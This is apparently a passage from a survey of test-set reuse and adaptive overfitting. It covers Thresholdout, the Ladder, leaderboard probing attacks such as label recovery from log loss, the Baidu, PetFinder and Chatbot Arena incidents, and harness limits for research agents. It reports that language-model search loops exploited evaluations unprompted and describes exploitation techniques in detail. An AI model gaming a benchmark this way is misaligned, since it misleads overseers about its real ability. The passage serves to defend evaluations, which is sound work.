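| How the team chooses versions and gets scores | Items needed for margin α | Growth in items when k rises from 1,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, plain scores | log(k)/α² | 1.4 times |
| Adaptive, plain scores | k/α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive, noisy scores | √k/α² | 10 times |
| Adaptive in r rounds | r·log(k)/α² | 1.4 times if r stays the same |

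The last row comes from an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that works even if nobody knows where one round of adaptive choices ends and the next begins. The algorithm uses up data only when a choice has led to overfitting. So for a developer, the number of times the results change the plan matters far more than the number of versions tested.

### The limit near n squared

When noise is added to the answers, the number of adaptive queries that a test of $n$ items can support grows roughly as $n^2$. Dwork and colleagues also found a method for answering exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of possible items, so no computer could run it on tests made of text or images.

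Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive queries from a sample of $n$ items. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about $n^2$. Both results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). They also require that items have more possible forms than the sample can cover. If the items have at least on the order of $n^2$ independent features, the $n^2$ limit holds without the cryptographic assumption, even for a method with unlimited computing time.

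The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which items are in the test. This analyst asks queries based on fingerprinting codes, a kind of watermark designed to trace pirated films to the people who leaked them. Accurate answers gradually reveal which items the test contains. Once the analyst knows nearly all of them, they can easily find a query whose answer on the test differs from its answer on the population. Encryption prevents the queries from revealing anything about the population to the program that answers them.

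The result means that no practical way of returning scores can protect a test indefinitely against every possible user, and that adding noise is already close to the best general protection. The figure of $n^2$ queries applies to a fixed and rather coarse margin. By the rough formula above, the number of queries for a margin $\alpha$ is about $n^2\alpha^4$. For 10,000 items, that gives 10,000 queries for a margin of 10 points, 625 for 5 points, and one for a single point, all far below the $n^2$ figure of 100 million.

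### Thresholdout

The general method adds noise to every answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that draws on the holdout only when the training score is misleading. It takes a training set, a holdout, a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$ of corrections, and works as follows:

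1. Add random noise to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. When the developer submits a version, check the budget. If no corrections remain, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the version's scores on the training set and on the holdout.
4. Draw fresh noise, add it to the working threshold, and compare the result with the gap between the two scores.
5. If the gap is no larger, return the training score.
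6. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score plus noise. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the working threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a version scores 90% in training and 88% on the holdout, the developer will almost always get the answer 90%, and so learns only that the training score is roughly right. If the version instead scores 80% on the holdout, the answer will be about 80%, and giving it uses up one correction. The noise in the threshold prevents a developer from working out the exact holdout score by submitting versions with slightly different gaps.

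Dwork and colleagues proved that if the holdout is large enough, every answer is close to the truth, with high probability, until the corrections run out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but roughly with the square root of the number of corrections. A developer who seldom overfits can therefore make a very large number of queries.

They tested Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined those with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.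 With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the classifier hardly overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within 4 points.

In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label. A classifier using just those 20 could be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection had not hidden the real pattern.

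The analyst in this experiment followed a common strategy and was not trying to attack the holdout. But the setting suits Thresholdout, because a simple classifier's training score is often a fair guide to its holdout score. A large neural network may get nearly all its training examples right, and then almost every query would use up a correction. The proof allows any first estimate, so a developer could replace the training score with the score on a separate validation set.

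### The Ladder

A competition organiser needs less than an accurate score for every entry. It is enough to know how good the best one so far is. After round $t$, let $R_t$ be the error rate on display and $m_t$ the lowest true error rate among the versions submitted so far. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest value that the gap $|R_t - m_t|$ reaches in any of the $k$ rounds. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps this small. The organiser sets a step size $\eta$, and the program does the following:

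1. Start with a best error rate of infinity.
2. Receive a version and compute its error rate on the test.
3. If this is lower than the displayed best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If the step is one point and the displayed error rate is 20%, the display stays at 20% for a version with 19.4% errors and for one with 35%. It changes to 19% for a version with 18.7% errors. The developer therefore doesn't see small lucky gains and can't build on them.

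The proof counts possible histories, as in the repair above, but there are far fewer of them here. The display can change only about $1/\eta$ times, because the error rate cannot fall below zero. A history is determined by when the changes happened and what the new values were. The developer could therefore have submitted at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ versions, and this number replaces $k$ in the formula for versions fixed in advance. A smaller step $\eta$ makes the display more precise but allows more changes. With the step size that best balances the two, the leaderboard error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where the number of submissions again appears only inside a logarithm.

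The hardness results don't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't give an accurate score for every version. A developer who needs to know exactly how bad a failed version was cannot use it.

Choosing a step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a rule that sets it automatically. The rule updates the displayed score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two versions. On 10,000 items, two versions that disagree about 10% of the items would need to differ by about 0.3 points. This rule has no comparable proof. Blum and Hardt tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on judging photographs, and it produced nearly the same ranking as the organiser's own system. Because that competition had little overfitting, the result shows that the rule does little harm to rankings that are already sound. The evidence that it protects against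 overfitting comes from a simulated attack, in which it kept the leaderboard's bias small.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. This reduces the leaderboard error from about $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. To halve the error, the original Ladder needs eight times as many items and the noisy one needs about 5.7 times as many. If the versions were fixed in advance, four times as many would be enough. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can do better than $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores it releases stay close to the real test scores, so the noise is essential. Any further improvement would also improve on the best known methods for answering adaptive queries in general, which researchers have long failed to improve.

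### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder's guarantee depends on a single ranking, but many current benchmarks report results on several tasks, which users weigh differently. For example, three models submitted in turn might have error rates on two tasks of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). The second model beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model is the best so far under some weighting, so each one triggers new feedback.

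Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of such records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with $\log k$. But once the number of criteria is proportional to $\log k$, the test size has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as it does for general adaptive queries.

Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four benchmarks for language models, with five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, the attacker's entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and they leave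 open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

### Information instead of text or purpose

By this criterion, a score is trustworthy if the developer's choices were based on little information about the particular test items. The calculation does not include the wording of the training data or the developer's motives.

A team that never trains on the test problems, but uses the test score hundreds of times to choose between training recipes, can therefore get reliable scores or very misleading ones. If the team with 1,000 mathematics problems fixes 500 recipes in advance and picks the best, the margin of error is 7 points. If it sees each score before designing the next recipe, there is no useful guarantee. If the test also reveals which problems each version solved, the team can build a system that answers each test problem with a version that solved it. That system could score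 close to 100% without being any better at new problems.

Training on the public split reveals nothing about the test items beyond what the two sets have in common, so the theory gives no reason to object to it. Reading the failed test problems reveals more, because a problem's text contains far more information than a score, and none of the guarantees above cover it. The guarantees also don't cover contamination, because if a model saw the test items during pretraining, the independence that the proofs require was missing before the first query. The theory also can't show that the test items were drawn from the right population.

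### How far the theory fits real development

Critics can object that real developers, unlike the analysts in the proofs, do not use fingerprinting codes to reconstruct a test. The rebuilt ImageNet test supports them, since classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on it as on the original, despite years of reuse. Blum and Hardt reconcile this with the theory by explaining that researchers who react only when a new version clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points to further explanations, based on limits in how analysts behave and in the models they consider.

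These habits may not carry over to automated search. A program can react to differences of a tenth of a point that a person would ignore, and multi-task benchmarks give it many records to try to beat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* compares a language model's search loop to the adaptive analyst of the theory, and finds that leading models exploited the evaluation without being prompted to behave adversarially. These loops are still unlikely to do anything close to the worst case, but the absence of an attacker is less reassuring than it was with human researchers.

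The constants are a more serious difficulty. For 1,000 queries, a 5% risk, a margin of 5 points and a budget of one correction, the Thresholdout theorem requires a holdout of about 6.9 million items. About 2,100 items would be enough if all 1,000 versions were fixed in advance. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's proved margin is about 16 points, even with the best step size. Few benchmarks have 10,000 items, and many gains that developers care about are below one point.

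The proofs hold for test sets of these sizes, but smaller ones may work just as well in practice. Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a smaller holdout in their experiment than the theorem requires, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting. That was one experiment on synthetic data, so the result may not hold for other analysts. The theory is therefore more useful for comparing ways of returning scores than for certifying a particular score on an ordinary benchmark.

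Most of the proofs also assume that the items are independent draws from one population. Real items often come in groups, like DROP's questions about shared passages. An evaluator can treat each group as one unit, which makes the effective test smaller. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues extends part of the theory to data with any distribution. Strict differential privacy still limits how much an analyst can learn about such a dataset, but the bound is weaker. For a margin of 5 points, it requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and therefore about 20 times as much noise.

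### A budget fixed before the search

A research agent usually works inside a harness, the program that runs its experiments and returns the results. The operator can apply the theory in the harness by deciding, before the search begins, how many times the agent can query the test set and what each answer contains. The agent can still get full feedback from a separate development set, because a guarantee about the test set holds however the agent uses other data.

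Counting the possible score histories gives a limit on queries that holds for any agent. With 10,000 test items and at most a 5% risk that any score is off by more than 5 points, the limit is six versions if the harness returns exact scores and eleven if it rounds them to whole points. The count has to include failed runs that returned a score, and queries by other agents that share what they learn. If the operator adds queries because the last score was disappointing, that decision depends on the test, so the original calculation no longer applies.

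Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a harness called REUSE that allows much longer searches by returning only its decision. In each round, an agent proposes up to $K$ changes. The harness runs each changed system and the current one on the same hidden items, and counts only the items where exactly one of them succeeds. A change that is no real improvement should win at most half of these. The harness accepts a change only if it wins more than luck could plausibly explain, and returns which change it accepted, if any.

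How strict the harness has to be depends on how many histories were possible. By round $t$, with $p$ changes accepted so far, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ of them. If the operator accepts a total risk $a$ of ever adopting a false improvement, each comparison gets the share

$$\frac{a}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The guarantee requires that the hidden items played no part in development and that the agent receives only the decisions. In the experiments, a language model spent 200 rounds improving a classifier of forest types, with 2,000 or 10,000 hidden items. With other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, measured on 50,000 further items. With REUSE, all the accepted changes were real improvements, and the final systems were within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The experiments covered only one fairly simple task, on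 which the occasional false improvement evidently did little lasting harm.

An operator with a steady supply of new items can also test each update on a fresh sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides a risk budget among an agent's updates and the metrics used to judge them. Its guarantee holds only if the operator freezes each update before collecting the sample to test it on.

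The longer a search runs against a fixed test, the harder it is to confirm small improvements. Suppose REUSE has 10,000 items, a total risk of 5% and eight proposals per round, and the old and new systems differ on 10% of the items. In the first round, it can reliably detect a gain of about 1.2 points. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the gain has to be about 3.1 points to be detected reliably. An agent whose changes add half a point each would have to combine several of them on its development set before submitting the result.

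## Probing leaderboards in Kaggle and other competitions

Competition organisers have long had to cope with repeated testing, because they invite thousands of people to compete for prize money on the same test items. Researchers can use their records to compare what a deliberate attacker can do to a test with what happens when people simply try to win.

Kaggle, founded in 2010, is the most widely used platform for these contests. Entrants get a training set with answers and a test set without them, and submit a guess for every test item. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part without telling entrants which items belong to which. During the contest, a leaderboard shows each entry's score on the public part. Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end, and they alone decide the final ranking. In one contest on judging photographs, the public part contained 3,600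 of the 12,000 test images. Kaggle also limits how often entrants can submit and, according to Blum and Hardt, rounds scores to five decimal places.

The public part works as a validation set shared by all entrants, and the private part as a true test set. Entrants can still probe the leaderboard, which means submitting entries to learn about the hidden labels from their scores.

### Combining random guesses

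Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no model and no training data. Suppose the public part has $n$ items with yes-or-no labels. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and note their scores.
2. Reverse every list that scored below half, so that each "yes" becomes a "no".
3. For each item, take a majority vote of all the lists, and submit the result.

With 10,000 public labels, a random list typically misses 50% by about 0.4 points in one direction or the other. After the reversals, each list is therefore right about 50.4% of the time. With 1,000 lists, the correct answer to an item gets an average of 504 votes. The number of votes varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 16, so the correct answer wins the vote on about 60% of the items. In general,

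$$\text{public accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Accuracy on the private items stays at 50%, because no score ever depended on their labels.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here. In their simulation with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, Kaggle's system greatly overstated the final entry's accuracy, but the Ladder did not.

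Changing one guess at a time and checking whether the score changed would reveal at most 1,000 labels in 1,000 submissions, for an accuracy of 55%. The vote does better because each score gives a little information about every label. An accuracy of 60% is unlikely to win a contest, but an entrant with a good model could use either method on only the items that are hard for the model.

Neither of Kaggle's restrictions stops the attack. At five submissions a day, an attacker could make 450 in three months and reach about 57%. Rounding to five decimal places has no effect, because the attack depends on differences of nearly half a percentage point. To stop it, Kaggle would have to round scores to about a whole percentage point, which would also hide most of the progress that honest entrants make.

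### Reading labels from the log loss

Many contests use log loss to score the probabilities that entrants submit. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer, so a confident wrong answer raises the loss much more than a hesitant one. An attacker can choose the probabilities so that every possible set of labels produces a different score.

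Suppose three items have yes-or-no labels. The attacker sets the log-odds of "yes", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to 1, 2 and 4:

| Item | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" | Loss if the label is "yes" | Loss if the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| B | 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| C | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.018 |

A "no" label adds the item's log-odds to the loss a "yes" would give. If all three labels are "yes", the total loss is 0.458. Each of the eight possible sets of labels adds a different whole number from 0 to 7 to that total. If the leaderboard returns an average loss of 1.8194, the total is 5.458, so the "no" labels added 5. The only way to make 5 from 1, 2 and 4 is 1 + 4, so A and C are "no" and B is "yes".

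Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used the same principle in a real contest. Intel and MobileODT had asked entrants to sort images of the cervix into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle returned the log loss on all 512 test images, up to five times a day. Whitehill probed up to six images per submission. He gave the other images whose labels he didn't yet know equal probabilities for all three categories, which adds a known amount to the loss whatever their labels. Six images have 729 possible sets of labels. With seven, limited numerical precision kept him from finding probabilities that would give each possible set a distinguishable loss.

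He recovered all 512 labels and reached a loss of 0.00000 in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a classifier or even downloading the images. This put him fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, tied with several others.

The second stage used a larger test set, and the 512 images made up a quarter of it. The leaderboard still used only those images, so Whitehill kept his perfect score for about two more weeks. The final ranking used the whole set, and he dropped to 225th. He still finished ahead of nearly three-quarters of the entrants, although he had submitted equal probabilities for every new image. He recommends that organisers base the final ranking only on items that the leaderboard has never scored.

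Hiding which items the leaderboard scores makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Whitehill simulated a three-category test of 2,048 items in which the leaderboard scored a fixed but secret 512. When the score was given to five decimal places, he inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly. With three decimals he got 59.4%, and with one decimal 38.8%, not much better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) later proved that an attacker who submits suitable probabilities can recover all the labels for any number of categories.

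### What an AUC score gives away

Other contests use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the entrant gave the positive item the higher number. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example in which an entrant assigns four items the numbers 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third items must be positive and the others negative, because no other set of labels gives that score.

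On larger tests, a single AUC score usually fits a huge number of possible labellings. Whitehill proved that this number grows exponentially with the number of items for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1. However, an entrant with a very high score can still learn some labels for certain. If the entrant knows that a test has 45 negative and 55 positive items, an AUC of 0.985 means that the 7 lowest-ranked items must be negative and the 17 highest-ranked must be positive. Even a few labels can matter in a close contest. The top two entries in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, were only 0.0003 apart in AUC.

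Small test sets are the most vulnerable to probing. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) studied biomedical contests, whose organisers often cannot collect more data. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the patients for the public leaderboard. An attacker with unlimited submissions added one measurement at a time to a model, choosing each by its effect on the leaderboard score. Even with the Ladder in place, ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, brought the public error down to about 0.4, although the model was useless and its error on new patients should have been about 1.

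### What ordinary competitors do

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines how much public scores were inflated in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits test items at random between the public and private parts, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest that entrants have overfitted to the public items. This avoids a problem with the rebuilt ImageNet test, whose new images could simply have been harder than the old ones.

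They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, in three steps:

- They plotted the private against the public accuracy of every submission. If entrants had been overfitting, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy levelled off. In all but one contest, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal.
- They repeated this for the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, which had presumably adapted most to the leaderboard. Some gaps appeared, but they were typically small. Among the four contests with the most submissions, the largest gaps were about one point, and in one of these the private scores were the higher ones.
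- They calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Many contests had more large gaps than chance would explain. In the four largest contests, the top submissions deviated most from chance and each team's first submission least, as one would expect from mild overfitting.

The third step's result is compatible with the other two because many of these tests were very large. With 200,000 items, a gap of a few tenths of a point is statistically significant but matters little in practice.

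In 29 of the 34 contests, the average public and private scores across all submissions were within two points of each other. One of the other five contests had not divided its items at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people. In each of the remaining three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as a clear case of overfitting through reuse. They suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. The results looked similar in the 86 contests with other metrics, though the same statistical tests were not possible with the available records.

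*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that results like these "deeply surprised" its authors. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the platform's first 15 years, is more pessimistic and describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit. Its evidence includes plots of the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. These plots show that overfitting can happen, but not how often.

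Ranks in a contest can also change a lot without any overfitting, because entries with nearly equal scores will change places on any new set of items. When Blum and Hardt compared the ten best public entries in the photograph contest on the private images, only two differed significantly from the leader.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because the contests they studied already had limits. Entrants also had a strong reason to distrust small gains on the leaderboard, because they knew that only the private score would count. A developer who reports the public score as the final result doesn't have that reason.

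### Why attackers gain so much more

An attacker and an ordinary entrant can make the same number of submissions and see the same scores but use them differently. Suppose each submits 1,000 random lists of guesses for 10,000 public labels. An entrant who keeps the best list will score about 51.6%, and an attacker who combines all the lists will reach 60%. With $k$ submissions, the gain from keeping the best list grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln k}$, while the gain from combining the lists grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

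Real entries inflate the score by even less than the 1.6 points from keeping the best random list, partly because versions of one model share most of their mistakes. Another reason is that a model has to produce its answers from a general rule learned on the training data. A change to that rule affects thousands of items at once, whereas an attacker can set each answer separately.

Someone who averages many models and weights them by their public scores is partly doing what someone attacking the leaderboard does, even if they only want a better model. Their public score will usually be inflated much less, because their models really differ in quality and there are fewer of them.

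### Baidu's extra accounts

In May 2015, the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet, slightly better than Google's 4.82%. The benchmark's organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to the server that held the test labels. In June they announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days. They asked the team not to submit again for a year. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the team's leader.

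The team had clearly broken the rule, but it is hard to say how much this helped. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good systems made independent mistakes, the best-scoring one would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of the 0.24-point lead over Google. Shared mistakes would make this effect smaller, but adjusting each system based on earlier scores could have made it larger. However much the extra submissions helped, the comparison was unfair to teams that had kept to two a week.

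### The PetFinder disqualification

A private test set protects the final ranking only if nobody can get its answers elsewhere. In 2019, the Malaysian animal-welfare site PetFinder.my ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find a home. Entrants submitted code, which Kaggle ran on the private test set. In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the winning team because it had obtained the answers for that set and hidden them in an outside dataset that its code loaded.

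The code replaced the model's prediction with the true answer for only about one pet in ten, so the score was high but believable. Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, discovered the trick while helping PetFinder.my use the winning solutions. Submission limits and the split between public and private scores had not prevented the cheating, because the team did not need the leaderboard to learn the answers. A new test on pets listed after the contest would have shown that the advantage did not carry over.

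### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which are used to rank the models. Nobody can memorise the test, because there is no fixed list of questions and the requests are always new. However, a company can still benefit from chance by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best.

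Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had tested 10 between January and March. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

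Suppose a company enters $N$ variants that are all equally good, with true rating $\theta$. Each measured rating has a standard error $\sigma$, and the errors are independent. The expected rating of the best is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le N} \hat\theta_i\right] = \theta + e_N\,\sigma,$$

where $e_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 variants $e_N$ is about 1.5, for 27 it is about 2.0, and for 50 it is about 2.25. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore appear about two standard errors better than it is.

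With fewer votes, a rating has a larger standard error, and picking the highest-rated of several entries gains more points. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 13. Singh, Nan and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so picking the best of 27 such entries would add more than 20.

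The operator, LMArena, disputed much of the study. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the simple formula gives. LMArena also objects to the study's simulation because the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The study also reports the simulated gain inconsistently. Its summary mentions about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena points out that the ratings of the two identical entries were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but choosing the best of several entries yields a higher rating precisely because such chance differences occur.

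The bias also shrinks as new votes come in after the company chooses a variant. It falls by half if the variant gets as many new votes as it had before and the site pools them all, and it disappears if the site discards the old votes. LMArena adds that variants can differ in quality, so testing them can help a company release a better model. The study's other experiment is consistent with this. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance.

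The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Singh, Nan and colleagues say only some companies seem to have known they could test several at once. They recommend that LMArena set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanently publish every score. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first public reply for not addressing the main complaint, that companies could publish only their best score.

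Private testing also gives companies more of the site's requests to train on. In one experiment, Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

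Llama 4 caused a separate dispute because the version Meta had entered publicly was not the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

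The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test several variants before release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested this way stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena's April 2026 rules also require written confirmation that the released model is identical to the tested one. These rules address inflated scores and substituted models, but do not require companies to publish the scores of the variants they drop.

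### Hidden variants on fixed tests

On the Arena, each variant gets its own votes, so it is reasonable to assume that their errors are independent. On a fixed test, all the variants answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a model's lead must be to remain convincing if the model was the best of several hidden variants. In its examples, 27 correlated variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, because a company gains less by choosing among variants whose scores are more alike.

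Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tested or how similar they are, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each degree of similarity, how many hidden variants the company could have tested without invalidating its published lead. The method assumes the company fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a company that designs each variant in response to the previous one's score.

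They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed tests. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming that no hidden variants had been tested.

### Does keeping a benchmark private help?

The main argument for private benchmarks is that developers cannot train on test items they have never seen, but repeated scoring still reveals information about those items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 systems each had a 50% chance of solving each task and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 69% by luck. The mistakes of real entries are much less independent, but 100 tasks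 is far below the minimum of 10,000 that the Kaggle study suggests.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared public and private benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. By their measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated, and there was no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

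This is weak evidence about secrecy, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also different from overfitting, since models that become very good at a task will have scores bunched near the top even on a perfectly secret test. In the study, a benchmark's age and number of test items predicted saturation more consistently, but the link with the number of items is partly built into the measure, which counts a given gap between models as more meaningful on a larger test.

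Private benchmarks also require trust in whoever runs them. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company might shape a secret test to favour paying clients, and outsiders would have no way to notice. They propose following the makers of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, who keep the questions and answers secret but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Questions can also leak when an AI model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send them there and the developer can record them.

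### Contest rules for research agents

A research agent that submits predictions and receives scores is like a Kaggle entrant who can make submissions day and night. The log-loss attack needs only a short program, and an agent told to lower the loss might find it without being told to cheat. The operator can make this harder by returning only rounded accuracy and by requiring the agent to submit prediction code instead of a list of answers. Neither measure is enough on its own, because code can generate random guesses for the voting attack, and the PetFinder winners' code carried the answers with it. The operator should also control which files the code can load.

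The cap on submissions has to cover the whole project, since thirty copies of an agent with separate allowances would have the same effect as Baidu's thirty accounts. The record should include every variant scored, so readers can judge how much of the final lead could be due to picking the highest-scoring one.

A cap on submissions strict enough to stop an attacker would make development nearly impossible, because with 10,000 yes-or-no labels the voting attack gains a percentage point after about ten submissions. The operator can allow many more submissions if the final score comes from items the leaderboard has never used and the agent never sees that score.

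## How short a description reproduces the result

Limits on submissions protect a test only if somebody sets them at the start and enforces them. For many public benchmarks nobody did, and nobody knows how many versions researchers have scored on them. The description-length criterion doesn't require this history because it applies to the finished method. If a developer can describe the method in a few words to someone who has never seen the test, and that person gets the same score, so short a description cannot contain much information about particular test items.

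Bits measure the amount of information in a description. A developer who only chose the best-scoring of 1,000 recipes can report that choice in 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 options. Passing on memorized answers to 1,000 yes-or-no test items would take 1,000 bits.

### A referee who slept through the benchmark

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine a referee who has to rebuild a model from a written description and the public training data. The referee knows all the mathematics and machine learning that was known when the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the length in bits of the shortest description that would let this referee reproduce the claimed result.

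The referee would understand "Train with momentum 0.9", because researchers had studied momentum, a way of smoothing the steps of training, long before ImageNet. But the referee wouldn't know Batch Normalization, a technique for rescaling the signals inside a network. It came after ImageNet and may have become popular because it raised scores on tests like ImageNet, so the description has to spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

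Two more obvious measures of length, the number of weights in the network and the length of the program, don't work. A network has millions of weights, far too many for a useful bound, but the description can leave them out because the referee retrains the network from random weights. Arora (2021) points out in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* that the program's length would have to include every software library it calls, since programmers wrote many of those libraries after the test set appeared.

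The bound follows from counting. There are $2^k$ possible descriptions of $k$ bits. The referee knows nothing about the test items, so each description leads to the same model whichever items are in the test. The formula for versions fixed in advance therefore applies, with $2^k$ as the number of versions:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It makes no difference how many other models the researchers tried or how they reacted to the scores.

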